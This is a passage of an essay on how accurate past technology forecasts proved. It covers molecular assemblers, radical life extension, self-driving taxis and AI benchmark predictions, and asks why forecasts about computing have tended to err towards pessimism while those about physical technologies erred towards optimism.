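Chemists have since folded DNA into chosen shapes and designed new proteins. In 2013 a team in Manchester built a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, but it took hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms several a second. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The word "nanotechnology" has come to include very small particles and the features on computer chips, so by a generous definition nanotechnology could be said to have arrived on time.

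Drexler had calculated how a finished assembler might perform. The forecast also depended on how long it would take to build the first one with tools that were nothing like it, and he had no measured trend for that. It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to technical difficulty, because most public money for nanotechnology went to materials and electronics, which left few people working on assemblers. A field with little funding can miss its forecast date even if the problem is no harder than expected.

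### Life extension

Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, argues that people could stay ahead of death from old age before medicine fully cures ageing, as long as treatments add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. He calls this threshold longevity escape velocity. In 2004 he suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be in their early eighties and would need the first treatments very soon.

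In the mid-2000s de Grey gave such treatments even odds of arriving within about 25 years if researchers had enough money. By 2021 his date for even odds was 2036. His forecast has slipped by several years but has not failed outright, and the condition about money makes it hard to test.

In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet S. Jay Olshansky, who studies population health, that somebody alive that year would reach 150 by 2150. Each put $150 into an investment fund, and they later doubled the stakes. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest documented life. Her unbroken record is only weak evidence against Austad so far, since a baby born in 2000 won't reach 122 until 2122.

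In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and his colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, Hong Kong and the United States. In most of these places, gains had slowed and were below 0.3 years per year, the rate the paper defines as radical life extension. Longevity escape velocity requires a gain of at least one year per year, more than three times that rate.

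These figures show that ordinary medicine isn't approaching escape velocity. De Grey's forecast depends on treatments that repair the damage of ageing. No such treatments were in general use, so the statistics can't show how well they would work. The trend does refute Kurzweil's expectation that gains in life expectancy would accelerate by themselves.

### Self-driving cars

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Even if that small area counts, the service arrived three years later than Brin predicted. If he meant that people in most cities would be able to use one, his forecast had still not come true by February 2026, when Waymo reported giving more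 than 400,000 rides a week, but in only six American metropolitan areas.

Elon Musk's predicted dates were much further off. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

Arizona's experience with self-driving cars helps separate technical delays from regulatory ones. In 2015 the governor ordered state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles, yet Waymo took another five years to open its service there. Most of that delay must have been technical. Engineers had underestimated how much harder it is to handle nearly every situation than to handle ordinary traffic. A taxi needs that reliability, because even a car that impresses people in a demonstration is useless as a taxi if it makes one serious mistake in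 a thousand trips.

Regulation mattered more in California. Waymo began giving its own employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, and the state let it charge the public for rides at all hours from August 2023. Rules therefore account for at most about a year and a half of delay, and less if Waymo needed some of that time for testing. California also delayed a rival, Cruise, by suspending its permits in October 2023, but it did so because of a technical failure in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle.

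### AI forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests as of June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
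| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly overestimated how hard mathematics would be for AI, but they slightly underestimated how hard it would be to make image recognition robust. Someone who remembers only the mathematics result will conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute found similar errors in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July. Participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology is a less likely explanation for their error about AI.

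These results fit Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress and Erdil's guess that the Olympiad gold was five years away. But companies put extra effort into well-known tests, so a forecaster can underestimate progress on a test without underestimating progress towards a system that can do somebody's job.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also made errors. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025. The best score was about 75%. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028.

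That calculation assumes that the shortfall stays the same, but within months the authors thought it had shrunk. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can take over a leading company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster. That was still more than a year later than in the scenario. An error of about a third in the rate of progress is much smaller than the superforecasters' error about the Olympiad, but predicting nine months ahead is also much easier than predicting three years ahead.

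### Whether computing is the exception

These cases suggest that forecasters either predict progress in computing accurately or underestimate its speed, but overestimate the speed of change in the physical world or society. Studies of large numbers of forecasts give this pattern some support. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but robots are physical machines, so this result only partly fits the pattern.

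Forecasters have underestimated progress in some fields and overestimated it in others. Most official forecasts of the cost of solar modules were far too pessimistic. Demographers have repeatedly announced upper limits on life expectancy that some country soon passed. James Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that these limits were passed, on average, five years after publication. In computing, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

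Collections of old forecasts also tend to reveal excessive optimism more readily than excessive pessimism. Most consist of statements that something will exist by a certain date. If the invention hasn't appeared by then, the forecast is plainly wrong, but if it arrives early, many judges count the forecast as a success even though the forecaster was too pessimistic. Inventions that nobody predicted don't appear in the collection, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious gap in their own study. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that respectable opinion has nearly always underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists have judged feasibility better but have often expected things too soon. A collection of futurists' predictions will therefore mostly show errors of optimism about timing.

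Albright's explanation covers more cases than the distinction between computing and everything else. Solar modules and computer chips both improved through many small steps, each of which made the product cheaper and paid for further work. Assemblers and treatments for ageing had no such record of improvement when people predicted when they would arrive. Self-driving cars and Simon's thinking machines used computers that were improving quickly, but the forecasters were predicting a complete system that had to work reliably, and faster chips were only part of what that required. The difference between predicting a test score and predicting a complete system also explains why AI could beat forecasts on mathematics while driverless taxis arrived years later than predicted.

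Anyone can find such an explanation once the results are known, so it needs testing on forecasts that people classify in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel are suitable for this. He published them on 1 January 2018, and they extend to 2050. In Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard*, he left the original wording unchanged and promised to grade the predictions every year for 32 years.
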